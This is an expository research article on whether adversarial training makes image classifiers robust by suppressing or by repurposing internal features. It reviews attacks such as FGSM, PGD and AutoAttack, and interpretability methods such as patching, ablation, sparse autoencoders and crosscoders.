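# Whether adversarial robustness comes from suppressing or repurposing internal features

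## Adversarial examples, robust networks and the question about their insides

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a neural network get it wrong. Typically, an attacker takes a photograph that the network classifies correctly and adds a pattern too faint for a person to notice. The network then gives a different answer, often with high confidence. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in 2013, and researchers have since proposed hundreds of defences. The most widely studied is adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns. This often makes the network robust, meaning that it resists such inputs. It is harder to determine what has changed inside the network. It may no longer respond to the attacker's pattern, it may respond much as before but use the response differently,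 or it may reach its decision by another route.

### Budgets and attacks

A budget, written ε, limits how much an attacker can change an image. Most of this research uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in all, and each value is a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers commonly measure the change in one of two ways. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change all 3,072 values by up to 8 steps each. A red value of 120, for example, may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an L2 budget of 0.5 allows a change of about 127 steps to one value, or about 2 steps to every value.

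Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under an attack of a given type and size, so the figure means very little unless both are reported.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed that such small changes do harm because their effects add up across many inputs. If a linear neuron has n inputs and its weights have average size m, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by εmn. The budget ε stays fixed as images get larger, but n grows. With 3,072 inputs, weights of average size 0.05 and ε at 8/255, the output moves by nearly 5, though no input moves by more than about 3% of its range.

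The same reasoning gives an attack, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and J the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows, for each colour value, whether increasing it would raise the loss. FGSM keeps only the gradient's sign and, in a single step, moves every value by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM with ε = 0.25 (on the 0-to-1 scale) to make one network misclassify 89.4% of the perturbed images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

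Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that FGSM is fast and rather crude. Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one. If a step takes the image outside the budget, PGD moves it back to the nearest allowed point.

PGD can still fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions, but the probability of the top class goes to 1 and the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published defence with almost this property, and PGD worked again when they divided its scores by a constant. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks.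 Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that rescaling the scores does not affect. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs and no gradients. On more than 50 defended networks from 35 papers, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 networks the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

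AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the field's main leaderboard, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). A network must withstand AutoAttack before any study can explain its robustness by internal changes, because a network that only hides its gradients isn't robust.

### Adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues already trained on a half-and-half mixture of clean and FGSM images, which cut the error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left it at 86% or more, so the direction of the perturbation is what counts. At larger budgets on CIFAR-10, however, networks trained against FGSM fit that one attack and stay helpless against PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, reported this failure and put the problem in the form that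 most later work uses:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of perturbations δ that the budget allows, L is the loss, and E is the average over the data. The inner problem is to find, for each training image, the perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer problem is to adjust the weights to lower the loss on those perturbed images. In practice, PGD runs the inner search for a handful of steps, then ordinary gradient descent updates the weights. This cycle repeats, with fresh perturbations computed against the current weights each time.

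Their CIFAR-10 network, at a budget of 8/255, scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. Ordinary training of the same architecture gave 95.2% on clean images. Robust networks have since improved on both clean and attacked images. The most robust CIFAR-10 network that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists from RobustBench reaches 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack at the same budget. Robust networks still trail ordinary ones on clean images, by an average of 7.6 points across the 96 networks on that RobustBench track for which Bunzel found a baseline of the same or a similar architecture.

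The adversarial training objective contains an input, a label, the weights and a loss, but no term for the hidden layers. Training pushes the output to stay correct within the perturbation budget, and any internal arrangement that achieves this satisfies the objective.

### Features and units

Interpretability researchers distinguish units from features, which everyday talk about "neurons" often conflates. A unit is one part of a network, such as a neuron, a convolutional channel (a filter applied across the whole image) or an attention head. A feature is a pattern in the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. If a layer had two neurons with activations a₁ and a₂, a feature for striped texture might correspond to 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂. Neither neuron represents the texture alone, and both may also contribute to other features.

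So a neuron's activity after robust training does not show whether a feature has survived. Neurons and features correspond least closely when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, a condition called superposition. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial vulnerability itself to this condition. Leonard Bereska's 2024 proposal, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness*, lists that explanation among at least five competing theories of why adversarial examples exist, and suggests training standard and robust networks on the same tasks and comparing their internal computations.

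### The 2019 account: fragile but useful features

The theory that shaped the debate comes from an older paper by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019). *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* argued that an attack works by changing something that does help predict the label. The paper defines a feature as any function f from the input to a number, which is broader than a direction in activations. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, meaning that it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if that average stays positive (or at least does not turn negative) even after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation within the budget for each input. A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor a cat's ears over a faint texture that predicts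 "cat" equally well.

In their main experiment, they first trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they then picked a target class at random, perturbed the image within an L2 budget of 0.5 until the classifier predicted that class, and relabelled the image to match. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "ship", and to a person the whole set looks mislabelled. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on the unmodified test set. It scored 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training.

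Only the perturbations tied the pictures to their labels, so the perturbations must carry information that also holds for real ships. A little ordinary, visible information about the target class may leak in with the perturbation. To guard against this, a second version of the experiment chose the target for each class by a fixed rule, so that the visible content pointed consistently to a wrong answer, and the new network still reached 43.7% accuracy.

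Ilyas and colleagues also used an adversarially trained network to rebuild the training images so that, as far as possible, only the features this network uses still predicted the label. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images gave 85.4% clean accuracy. Robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.25 was 48.2%, compared with 4.5% for ordinary training on the original images. At a budget of 0.5, it fell to 21.9%, far below the 70.9% from adversarial training.

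Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. The result for the relabelled images held up, with figures of 62.0% and 33.4%. The network trained on the rebuilt images did worse under a harder test, with 2.0% robust accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, against 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. Crawford and colleagues traced the gap to non-robust features that the new network had formed again from data meant to exclude them. If that is right, a network's features depend on how it was trained as well as on its training images.

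They also found attacks that the 2019 account does not cover. If a perturbation alters a real feature of the data, it should also affect other networks trained in the same way from different random starts. Against an ordinary network, 64% of successful perturbations at a budget of 1/255 had little effect on four such networks, compared with 0.2% at 8/255. Against an adversarially trained network, the share at 8/255 was 37%. So a fair share of the perturbations that still fool a robust network seem to exploit flaws specific to that network.

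Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raised a different objection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They found that non-robust features that work well for supervised classifiers are hardly usable by networks trained with self-supervised methods, which learn without labels. They therefore call these features shortcuts specific to one style of training. This is a good reason to doubt that the features are fundamental properties of images, but it does not contradict the finding that ordinary classifiers rely on them, and the question about robust networks depends only on that finding.

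### Same score, different insides

Ilyas and colleagues described adversarial training as a way to keep a network from picking up any "useful but non-robust combination of features". A network could avoid such a combination in several ways. In their simplified model, a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and answers according to the sign of the total. A fragile feature does no harm if the classifier lacks it, gives it a weight of zero, or has other features that cancel the damage whenever an attack flips it. Robust accuracy can be identical in all these cases. Researchers roughly use "suppression" to mean that the response to the adversarial pattern has shrunk, and "repurposing" to mean that the response remains but its effect on the output has changed.

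Networks that produce the same output can differ internally. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared two networks that each draw the same picture of a skull. One came from an evolutionary experiment called Picbreeder, and the other was trained by gradient descent to copy the result. Because these networks turn pixel coordinates into colours, Kumar and colleagues could display what every hidden neuron computes as an image. The evolved network had built the skull from fairly clean, reusable parts, while the trained copy had the same information scattered and entangled. This was a toy problem with one image, and it did not test robustness, but it shows that a network's internal structure can't be inferred from its output alone.

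Evolutionary search improves a population of candidate networks through repeated variation and selection. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that scores every candidate, picks parents from the better ones, mutates or recombines them to make offspring, keeps the best of old and new, and repeats. The loop needs no gradients, so it can alter a network's wiring as well as its weights. If the score is robust accuracy, selection favours any change that raises it, regardless of how that change works inside the network.

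The difference has practical consequences, beginning with accuracy. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) found that a network could classify tissue images with 59% accuracy using non-robust features alone, against 11% by chance. Adversarial training on the same images lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 76.1%, but raised it from 24.9% to 45.8% on corrupted versions, such as blurred or noisy ones. They did not examine which features the robust network still represented. If it had lost the non-robust features, regaining their contribution would require retraining, but if it still represented them and had only stopped using them, some of the lost accuracy might be easy to recover.

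Suppressed features that are easy to recover may also return when they aren't wanted. A new attack could target the features that had been cancelling the damage, and new training could restore a weight that robust training had reduced to zero. *BIRD* (2025) notes from earlier work that robust networks often lose their robustness after fine-tuning on new data. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses a simple mathematical model to suggest that this happens partly because adjusting all of a network's weights lets it pick up many weakly predictive, non-robust features together. But the loss could come from old features returning to use or from new ones forming, and the robustness score would be the same either way.

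In *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019), Shafahi and colleagues reset the last layers of robust networks and retrained only those layers on clean images. This training would favor any useful fragile features that the earlier layers still supplied, yet robustness did not drop. This suggests that the fragile features no longer reached the last layers in those networks. The experiment could not show whether the earliest layers still responded to the adversarial pattern and the layers in between filtered it out.

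## How an experiment can tell suppression from repurposing

Two quantities determine how much harm a feature does under attack. Its response is how much its activation changes when an attacker perturbs the input. Its effect is how much the network's output changes per unit of change in that activation. The retraining experiment by Shafahi and colleagues could not separate the two. Doing so requires measuring each one on its own.

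### Response times effect

A convenient measure of the output is the decision margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The network answers correctly while the margin is positive. For small changes,

change in margin ≈ r₁e₁ + r₂e₂ + … + rₙeₙ

Here rᵢ is the response of feature i, and eᵢ is its direct effect, meaning the change in the margin per unit of feature i while the other features in the sum stay fixed. In suppression, rᵢ shrinks. In repurposing, rᵢ remains but eᵢ changes. In compensation, both remain, and another feature adds a term of the opposite sign.

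Suppose an ordinary network correctly classifies a photograph of a cat with a margin of 2.0. Feature A, a faint texture that counts as evidence for "dog", is at 0 on the clean photograph. An attack raises A to 3, and each unit of A lowers the margin by 1, so the margin falls to −1 and the network classifies the photograph as "dog". Now suppose three robust networks each keep a margin of 1.4 under the same attack. The first has suppressed A, which rises only to 0.6 but still lowers the margin by 1 per unit. The second has repurposed A, which still rises to 3 but lowers the margin by only 0.2 per unit. In the third, A still rises to 3 and lowers the margin by 3, but feature B, also at 0 on the clean photograph, adds 2.4.

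| Network | A under attack | Direct effect of A | Margin under attack | Margin on the clean image with A's attacked value | Margin under attack without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Suppression | 0.6 | −1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Repurposing | 3 | −0.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Compensation, B depends on the image | 3 | −1 | 1.4 | −1 | −1 |
| Compensation, B depends on A | 3 | −1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | −1 |

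Recording A's activation identifies suppression, because A stops at 0.6 only in the suppressed network. To distinguish repurposing from compensation, an experimenter can copy A's attacked value into a run on the clean image. If B depends on the image, the clean image doesn't activate it, and the margin drops to −1. But if B sits in a later layer and depends on A, the copied value activates B, and the margin stays at 1.4, as in the repurposed network. Deleting B under attack distinguishes repurposing from both kinds of compensation, because the margin falls to −1 in both compensated networks and stays at 1.4 in the others.

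When B depends on A, each unit of A lowers the margin by 1 directly and raises it by 0.8 through B, so its total effect is −0.2. An experimenter who doesn't know about B can easily misinterpret this result. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes this arrangement, in which one component boosts or cancels another's signal, and recommends path patching to detect it. Path patching lets the injected value reach only one chosen target. If A's attacked value reaches the output while B keeps its clean value, the margin falls to −1, which reveals A's direct effect.

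Another useful test is to raise A by the same amount in every network, regardless of how much the attack changes A. Raising A to 3 on the clean image brings the suppressed network down to −1 and leaves the repurposed one at 1.4. The suppressed network is therefore still vulnerable to any stronger attack that can raise A that far.

Rerouting needs a separate test because the formula describes changes in the margin, not which features produced the original 2.0. If the robust network now relies on different units for its decision, deleting the units that the ordinary network relied on should barely affect the robust network's margin on clean images.

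Heimersheim and Nanda favour differences between scores over probabilities or accuracy. Most components add to a score. The same addition can change a probability by 1 or 40 percentage points, and it changes accuracy only if it changes the answer. The margin can also mislead, because an edit that only damages a network tends to pull all its scores together. A margin of −1 then moves towards 0, and the network seems to be recovering. Checking the individual class scores guards against this.

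### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that a feature's effect is the same at every activation level. Researchers rely on the same assumption in attribution patching, a fast method that multiplies the gradient of the output by the change in activation, instead of rerunning the network for every component. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error of this estimate as

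error = ½ δᵀHδ + a smaller remainder

where δ is the change in activation and H, the Hessian, measures how the gradient itself changes. Suppose the margin depends on A as 2 − 0.2a − 0.267a². At the clean image, where a = 0, the gradient is −0.2, and the network seems to have repurposed A. At a = 3 the margin is −1, as in the ordinary network. Zhang and Wang's reliability score divides the size of the ½δᵀHδ term by the size of the first-order estimate, which gives 2.4/0.6 = 4 here. They advise caution as the score approaches 1, because the error may then be as large as the estimate.

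Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from the layers after the patched component. Curvature measured across the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so inspecting one neuron's activation function does not help much. An early test in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the fast estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the real effects. The gradient can also be almost zero where a real change would matter. *AtP* (2024) describes this for attention, the step in which a language model weighs earlier words against one another. When nearly all the weight is on one word, small changes have almost no effect, but large ones can shift the weight. Gradients are good enough for making a shortlist of features, but showing that a feature is repurposed requires the actual intervention,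 with a change the same size as the one the attack produces.

### Patching and ablation

Activation patching is the general form of the injection experiment. The experimenter runs the network on one input and saves the activation of interest, then runs it on a second input and overwrites that activation with the saved value. The later layers compute as usual, and the experimenter compares the resulting margin with that of an unpatched run on the second input. Copying the activation from an attacked image into a run on the clean image tests whether the change in that activation is enough to lower the margin, and copying in the other direction tests whether reversing the change is enough to restore it.

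These two experiments can give different results. Suppose B switches on only when A is high and another part of the attacked pattern is present. Injecting A into the clean run leaves B off, and the margin drops by 3, from 2.0 to −1. Restoring A under attack also switches B off, and the margin rises by only 0.6, from 1.4 to 2.0. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call this difference of 2.4 the interaction between a component and the rest of the network. They prove that it is zero when the later layers are affine, meaning that they only scale, add and shift their inputs. Otherwise its size depends on how much the component changes, how much everything else changes, and how strongly the later layers curve.

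Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of language models by importance in both directions. The two rankings correlated at 0.996 when the paired prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, but at only 0.15 on a task in GPT-2 medium with more heavily altered prompts. The bound on the interaction depends on distances between activations, and an adversarial attack can move activations a long way while changing the pixels very little. The interaction may therefore be large even when the two images look almost the same, so an experiment on robust networks should run both directions.

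Ablation is a cruder method, in which the experimenter deletes each component in turn, usually by setting its output to zero, and measures the loss of performance. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) review this work and note that if two components do the same job, deleting either one has little effect, so both look unimportant. Deleting A under attack also fails to distinguish three of the cases in the worked example, because the margin rises from 1.4 to 2.0 in the suppressed network, the repurposed network, and the compensated network where B depends on A.

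Zero is an arbitrary replacement, since an activation of zero may never occur in normal use. A common alternative is the component's average over many inputs. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) measured how much the choice matters in a model of the fruit fly's visual system, where each of 604 types of connection could be replaced in turn. Gradient scores designed for replacement by an average ranked the true effects of that replacement well, with a correlation of 0.87. Scores designed for replacement by zero had a correlation of only 0.13 with the same effects. Both identified the 20 most important connections well. Changing the method may therefore leave the main components the same but change the sizes of their effects, which are needed to tell a repurposed feature from an unchanged one.

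An ablation can also do harm just by disturbing the network. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) controls for this in a vision network by comparing each deletion with a meaningless disturbance of the same size in the same place. If both lower the margin equally, we can't use the drop to infer what the deleted component computed.

Patching has a subtler form of this weakness. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that common interventions often produce internal states that no natural input would. A model in such a state can give the expected answer through a mechanism it doesn't normally use. To study this, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved normally,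 but some interventions activated them. Liu and Chen tested whether the distance between the edited activation and natural ones could be used to detect these cases. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the two simplest distance measures did worse than guessing at identifying the successful interventions that relied on a hidden pathway.

Liu and Chen had more success with a test in the later layers. They forced every later neuron to stay within its natural range and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test worked well when individual neurons had left that range, but was unreliable when only the combination of neurons was abnormal. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their range, so the danger may be small for ordinary patches. Raising A to 3 in a network that has suppressed it is riskier, because A does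 not get that high on clean or attacked images. If the margin falls, A may still have its old effect, or the edit may have triggered an effect that no real image could.

### Self-repair

Deleting a component can also change what later components do. They are usually thought to make up for part of the loss, an effect called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when a layer was deleted from a language model recalling facts, later layers partly restored the output. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measure self-repair as the difference between what a component adds directly to the correct word's score and how much that score falls when the component is deleted. If an attention head adds 0.5 and its deletion lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for 0.3.

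Rushing and Nanda found that this repair was incomplete and varied widely from one word to the next, sometimes exceeding the original loss. Perhaps 30% of it came from a normalisation step that rescales the network's activations. Deleting a head usually made the total activation smaller, so the rescaling enlarged whatever remained without any component changing its function. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

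Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one. They studied four language models judging statements true or false, and located one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, they turned the signal down in steps. Full strength was λ = 1, no signal was λ = 0, and a complete reversal was λ = −1. They then measured how much each later component contributed to the verdict, and fitted a straight line:

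contribution = own + γλ

Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A component with a negative slope works against the signal in the intact network. When the signal weakens, the component opposes it less, which looks like repair. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the components' contributions at intermediate strengths reasonably well, which is more consistent with a steady opposing influence than with a backup that switches on after damage.

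Ahmad and colleagues attribute no more than 4.5% of self-repair to the normalisation step. Their main evidence comes from one task and from components chosen for their links to words about truth and falsehood, while Rushing and Nanda sampled general text. It therefore remains doubtful that a single explanation covers all self-repair. But even without adversarial training, ordinary networks contain features like B in the worked example, which cancels 0.8 of every unit of A. Finding such a feature in a robust network shows that robust training produced it only if the same measurement gives a weaker slope in the ordinary network.

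The experimenter also has to find B. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proposes deleting the main components, then deleting each of the others in turn to find those whose deletion matters more than it did in the intact network. For a robust network, the natural version would be to compare each component's importance on clean and attacked images.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Researchers must locate feature A before they can run any of these experiments. A linear probe is the simplest way to look for it. The researcher records a layer's activations on many labelled images, for instance clean and attacked ones, fits a weighted sum of the activations that predicts the label, and tests it on new images. High accuracy means that a linear readout can extract the information from the layer, but the network itself may not use it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson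 and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general limit of probes, which detect correlations rather than causal variables.

Probe accuracy is also a poor measure of suppression because it depends on the size of the response relative to the background variation. If the response is 3 with variation of 1 in the ordinary network, and 0.6 with variation of 0.1 in the suppressed network, a probe can do better on the suppressed network. A flexible probe can also learn the task by itself, so a standard control is to train the same probe on random labels and see how well it does.

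A probe finds only what its labels describe. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, looks for features without labels. It is a second network, trained to rewrite a layer's activations h as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

z = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

The encoder, W₁, turns h into a long list z of feature activations, and σ sets most of them to zero. Each column of the decoder, W₂, is the direction of one feature, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Training lowers the squared difference between h and ĥ while keeping z sparse, either with a penalty or by allowing only a fixed number of non-zero entries. To measure the features' responses to an attack, a researcher runs clean and attacked images through the network and the SAE and sees which entries of z change. To measure the features' effects, the researcher must change an entry, pass the altered activations on to the rest of the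 network, and measure the margin.

The features in an SAE's dictionary depend partly on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. They counted two features as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions. For SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features matched. Many of the unmatched features had clear interpretations, so a single SAE probably misses some of the model's features.

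Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement between runs than Paulo and Belrose did. They trained 96 SAEs with about 16,000 features each on GPT-2, and on average a feature reappeared in about three-quarters of the other runs. The smaller dictionary may explain much of the difference, since Paulo and Belrose also saw more agreement with smaller dictionaries. The features that almost always reappeared carried most of the information about the activations and the next word. Those that almost never reappeared mattered much less, and they changed from run to run but together covered similar regions of activation space. The SAEs seem to have found the same region each time and divided it differently.

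If feature A appears in the ordinary network's SAE but not in the robust network's, the robust network may have dropped it, or the second SAE may have divided the same region of activation space into different features. Training several SAEs on each network helps distinguish these cases. The SAEs' training data also needs to include attacked images, because an SAE trained only on clean images is unlikely to learn a pattern that only attacks produce.

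### Finding the same feature in two networks

The cosine similarity between features from two dictionaries is meaningful only if the features lie in the same space. Separately trained networks don't share coordinates, so channel 17 of one has no special relation to channel 17 of the other. Coordinates roughly carry over if the robust network began as a copy of the ordinary one. Otherwise, the researcher has to match features by how they behave on the same images, or train one dictionary for both networks.

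A crosscoder is such a shared dictionary. For each input it computes a single list of feature activations, f₁, f₂ and so on, and gives every feature two directions, one per network:

ĥ(ordinary) = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

ĥ(robust) = f₁d₁′ + f₂d₂′ + … + b′

If d₁ is long and d₁′ has shrunk to zero, feature 1 seems to exist only in the ordinary network. Similar lengths suggest that both networks have the feature.

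A crosscoder can wrongly report that a feature exists in only one network. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compared the language model Gemma 2 2B before and after chatbot training. The usual crosscoder reported 3,176 features found only in the chatbot, but most turned out to exist in both versions. The paper traced the error to the penalty that keeps the dictionary sparse, which can push a feature's direction to zero in the network where the feature is weaker. In a robust network, this would make a weakened feature look like a missing one. The crosscoder may also give a shared feature a separate dictionary entry for each network, making it look like two exclusive features.

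Replacing the penalty with a limit on the number of active features, a method called BatchTopK, removed most of these errors. Minder and colleagues also devised a direct check. They take a feature that seems exclusive to one network and find the multiple of it that best explains the other network's activations. If this multiple is near zero relative to the one for the feature's own network, that supports the claim that the other network lacks the feature.

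Separately trained networks are harder to compare. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports no clear division between shared and exclusive features in two language models of different designs. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, describe a bias opposite to the one Minder and colleagues found. A crosscoder reduces its error fastest by learning features that help reconstruct both networks, so it learns exclusive features late or not at all. To correct this, they reserve part of the dictionary for each network. In artificial data with known features, this recovered more of the exclusive features but usually also mislabelled more shared features as exclusive. They therefore checked exclusivity by model stitching, which uses a trained linear map to carry activations from one network to the other.

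Even a well-trained crosscoder can miss suppression. It gives each feature one activation per input, shared by both networks, and only the length and direction of the feature's vector differ between them. Suppose a feature responds equally to real fur in both networks, but an attack activates it only in the ordinary one. No fixed pair of lengths can represent this. Minder and colleagues acknowledge a closely related limit, which is that their method cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that now activates on different inputs. A crosscoder can suggest which features to compare, but their responses to the attack have to be measured in each network separately.

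### A new job for a neuron or for a feature

Neurons are easier to match between an ordinary network and a robust one when the robust network starts as a copy of the ordinary one, because the experimenter can follow each neuron through training. If a neuron responded to fine speckle before adversarial training and to dogs' snouts afterwards, training has repurposed that neuron, but this doesn't show what happened to the speckle feature. The feature may have vanished, which is suppression, or it may have moved to other neurons and kept its old effect.

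Individual neurons can also respond differently to a feature even when the network represents it just as strongly. Suppose the speckle feature lies along 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂ in the ordinary network and along 0.8a₁ − 0.6a₂ in the robust one. Both neurons now respond differently to speckle, and the second neuron's response has changed sign, but the feature may be as strong as before. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single neurons often respond to several unrelated features, so a change in the images that most activate a neuron can reflect a change in any of those features.

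The conclusion can depend on the choice of features even when nobody disputes the measurements. In the compensated network of the worked example, the attack raises A by 3 and B by 2.4, and their effects are −1 and +1. The same activations can be described equally well by the directions D = (B − A)/√2 and S = (A + B)/√2. D then moves by −0.42 with an effect of 1.41, and S moves by 3.82 with an effect of zero. The total is still −0.6, but neither direction compensates for the other. If B had the same effect in the ordinary network and the attack did not move it there, D moved by −2.12 in that network. A researcher who took D as the feature would report that robust training had suppressed its response to a fifth of what it was in the ordinary network.

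Researchers cannot choose between these descriptions by arithmetic alone. A and B are better candidates for features if they vary independently on ordinary images, if dictionaries trained from different seeds consistently include them, and if changing one alone has an effect that makes sense. Researchers should choose a description before measuring any responses to the attack, since otherwise they could interpret the same robust network as evidence for either suppression or compensation.

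## Toy networks and ResNet18: does robust training drop features?

In a toy network, the experimenter builds the features into the data, so there is no dispute about which directions are the features. Several researchers have used such networks to test one form of suppression. A layer in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap, and an attacker may be able to exploit the overlap. If so, robust training might work by dropping some of the features.

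### How an attacker uses interference

Suppose a network receives three numbers, each the amount of evidence for one class, and must output the class with the most evidence. Its hidden layer has only two dimensions. It represents class 1 with the direction (1, 0), class 2 with (0, 1) and class 3 with (0.71, −0.71). The hidden activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the evidence for its class. The score of a class is the dot product of this activation with the class's direction. The first two directions are at right angles, but the third overlaps with both, so evidence for class 3 also raises the score of class 1 and lowers that of class 2. Researchers call this interference.

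When the evidence for classes 1, 2 and 3 is 0.5, 0.7 and 0, their scores are 0.5, 0.7 and −0.14, and the network correctly answers class 2. If an attacker raises the evidence for class 3 from 0 to 0.2, class 2 still has the most evidence, but the hidden activation moves from (0.5, 0.7) to (0.64, 0.56), and the network answers class 1. With three dimensions, each class could have its own axis, so the same change would raise only the score of class 3, to 0.2.

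Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derive the best attack on a linear network of this kind. To move the answer from class j to class k within an L2 budget, the attacker should change the input in the direction

δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_k − w_j)

where W maps the input to the hidden layer, and w_j and w_k are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. In the example, the three inputs should change in the ratio 1 : −1 : 1.41, so the input for class 3, which has nothing to do with the choice between classes 1 and 2, changes most. A budget just over 0.1 is enough, and it leaves the evidence at about 0.55, 0.65 and 0.07, with class 2 still ahead. Without interference, the attacker would need a budget just over 0.14, and by then class 1 really would have more evidence than class 2. The network's new answer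 would be correct.

Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on larger versions of this task and let them learn their own directions. PGD's attacks were close to the predicted ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. When they gave the hidden layer one dimension per class, the networks learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks changed the network's answer without also changing the correct answer. In another control, they forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to all the others, and attacks between the remaining classes did not change that class's inputs.

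Widening a layer also gives the network more capacity. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that the control changes the width relative to the number of classes. Stevinson and colleagues partly address this by holding the width fixed and adding classes. With two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 75.8% at two classes per dimension to 31.0% at three and 11.1% at four. With five dimensions, it fell from 87.2% to 59.0% and 33.5% at the same numbers of classes per dimension. Crowding therefore lowers robust accuracy at a fixed width, and extra width raises it at the same level of crowding.

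The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow linear layer just before the class scores of a vision transformer. As they narrowed this layer from ten dimensions to two on CIFAR-10, the pattern of attacks across classes followed the layer's geometry more closely. But widening it from two dimensions to ten raised robust accuracy at an attack budget of 2/255 only from 11.5% to 13.8%, while clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. They note that accuracy on blurred and noisy images also rose with width, and conclude that the vulnerability isn't just a shortage of capacity. That seems right, but relieving the crowding in the last layer barely protected the network, so most of its vulnerability must come from elsewhere, perhaps from interference in earlier layers.

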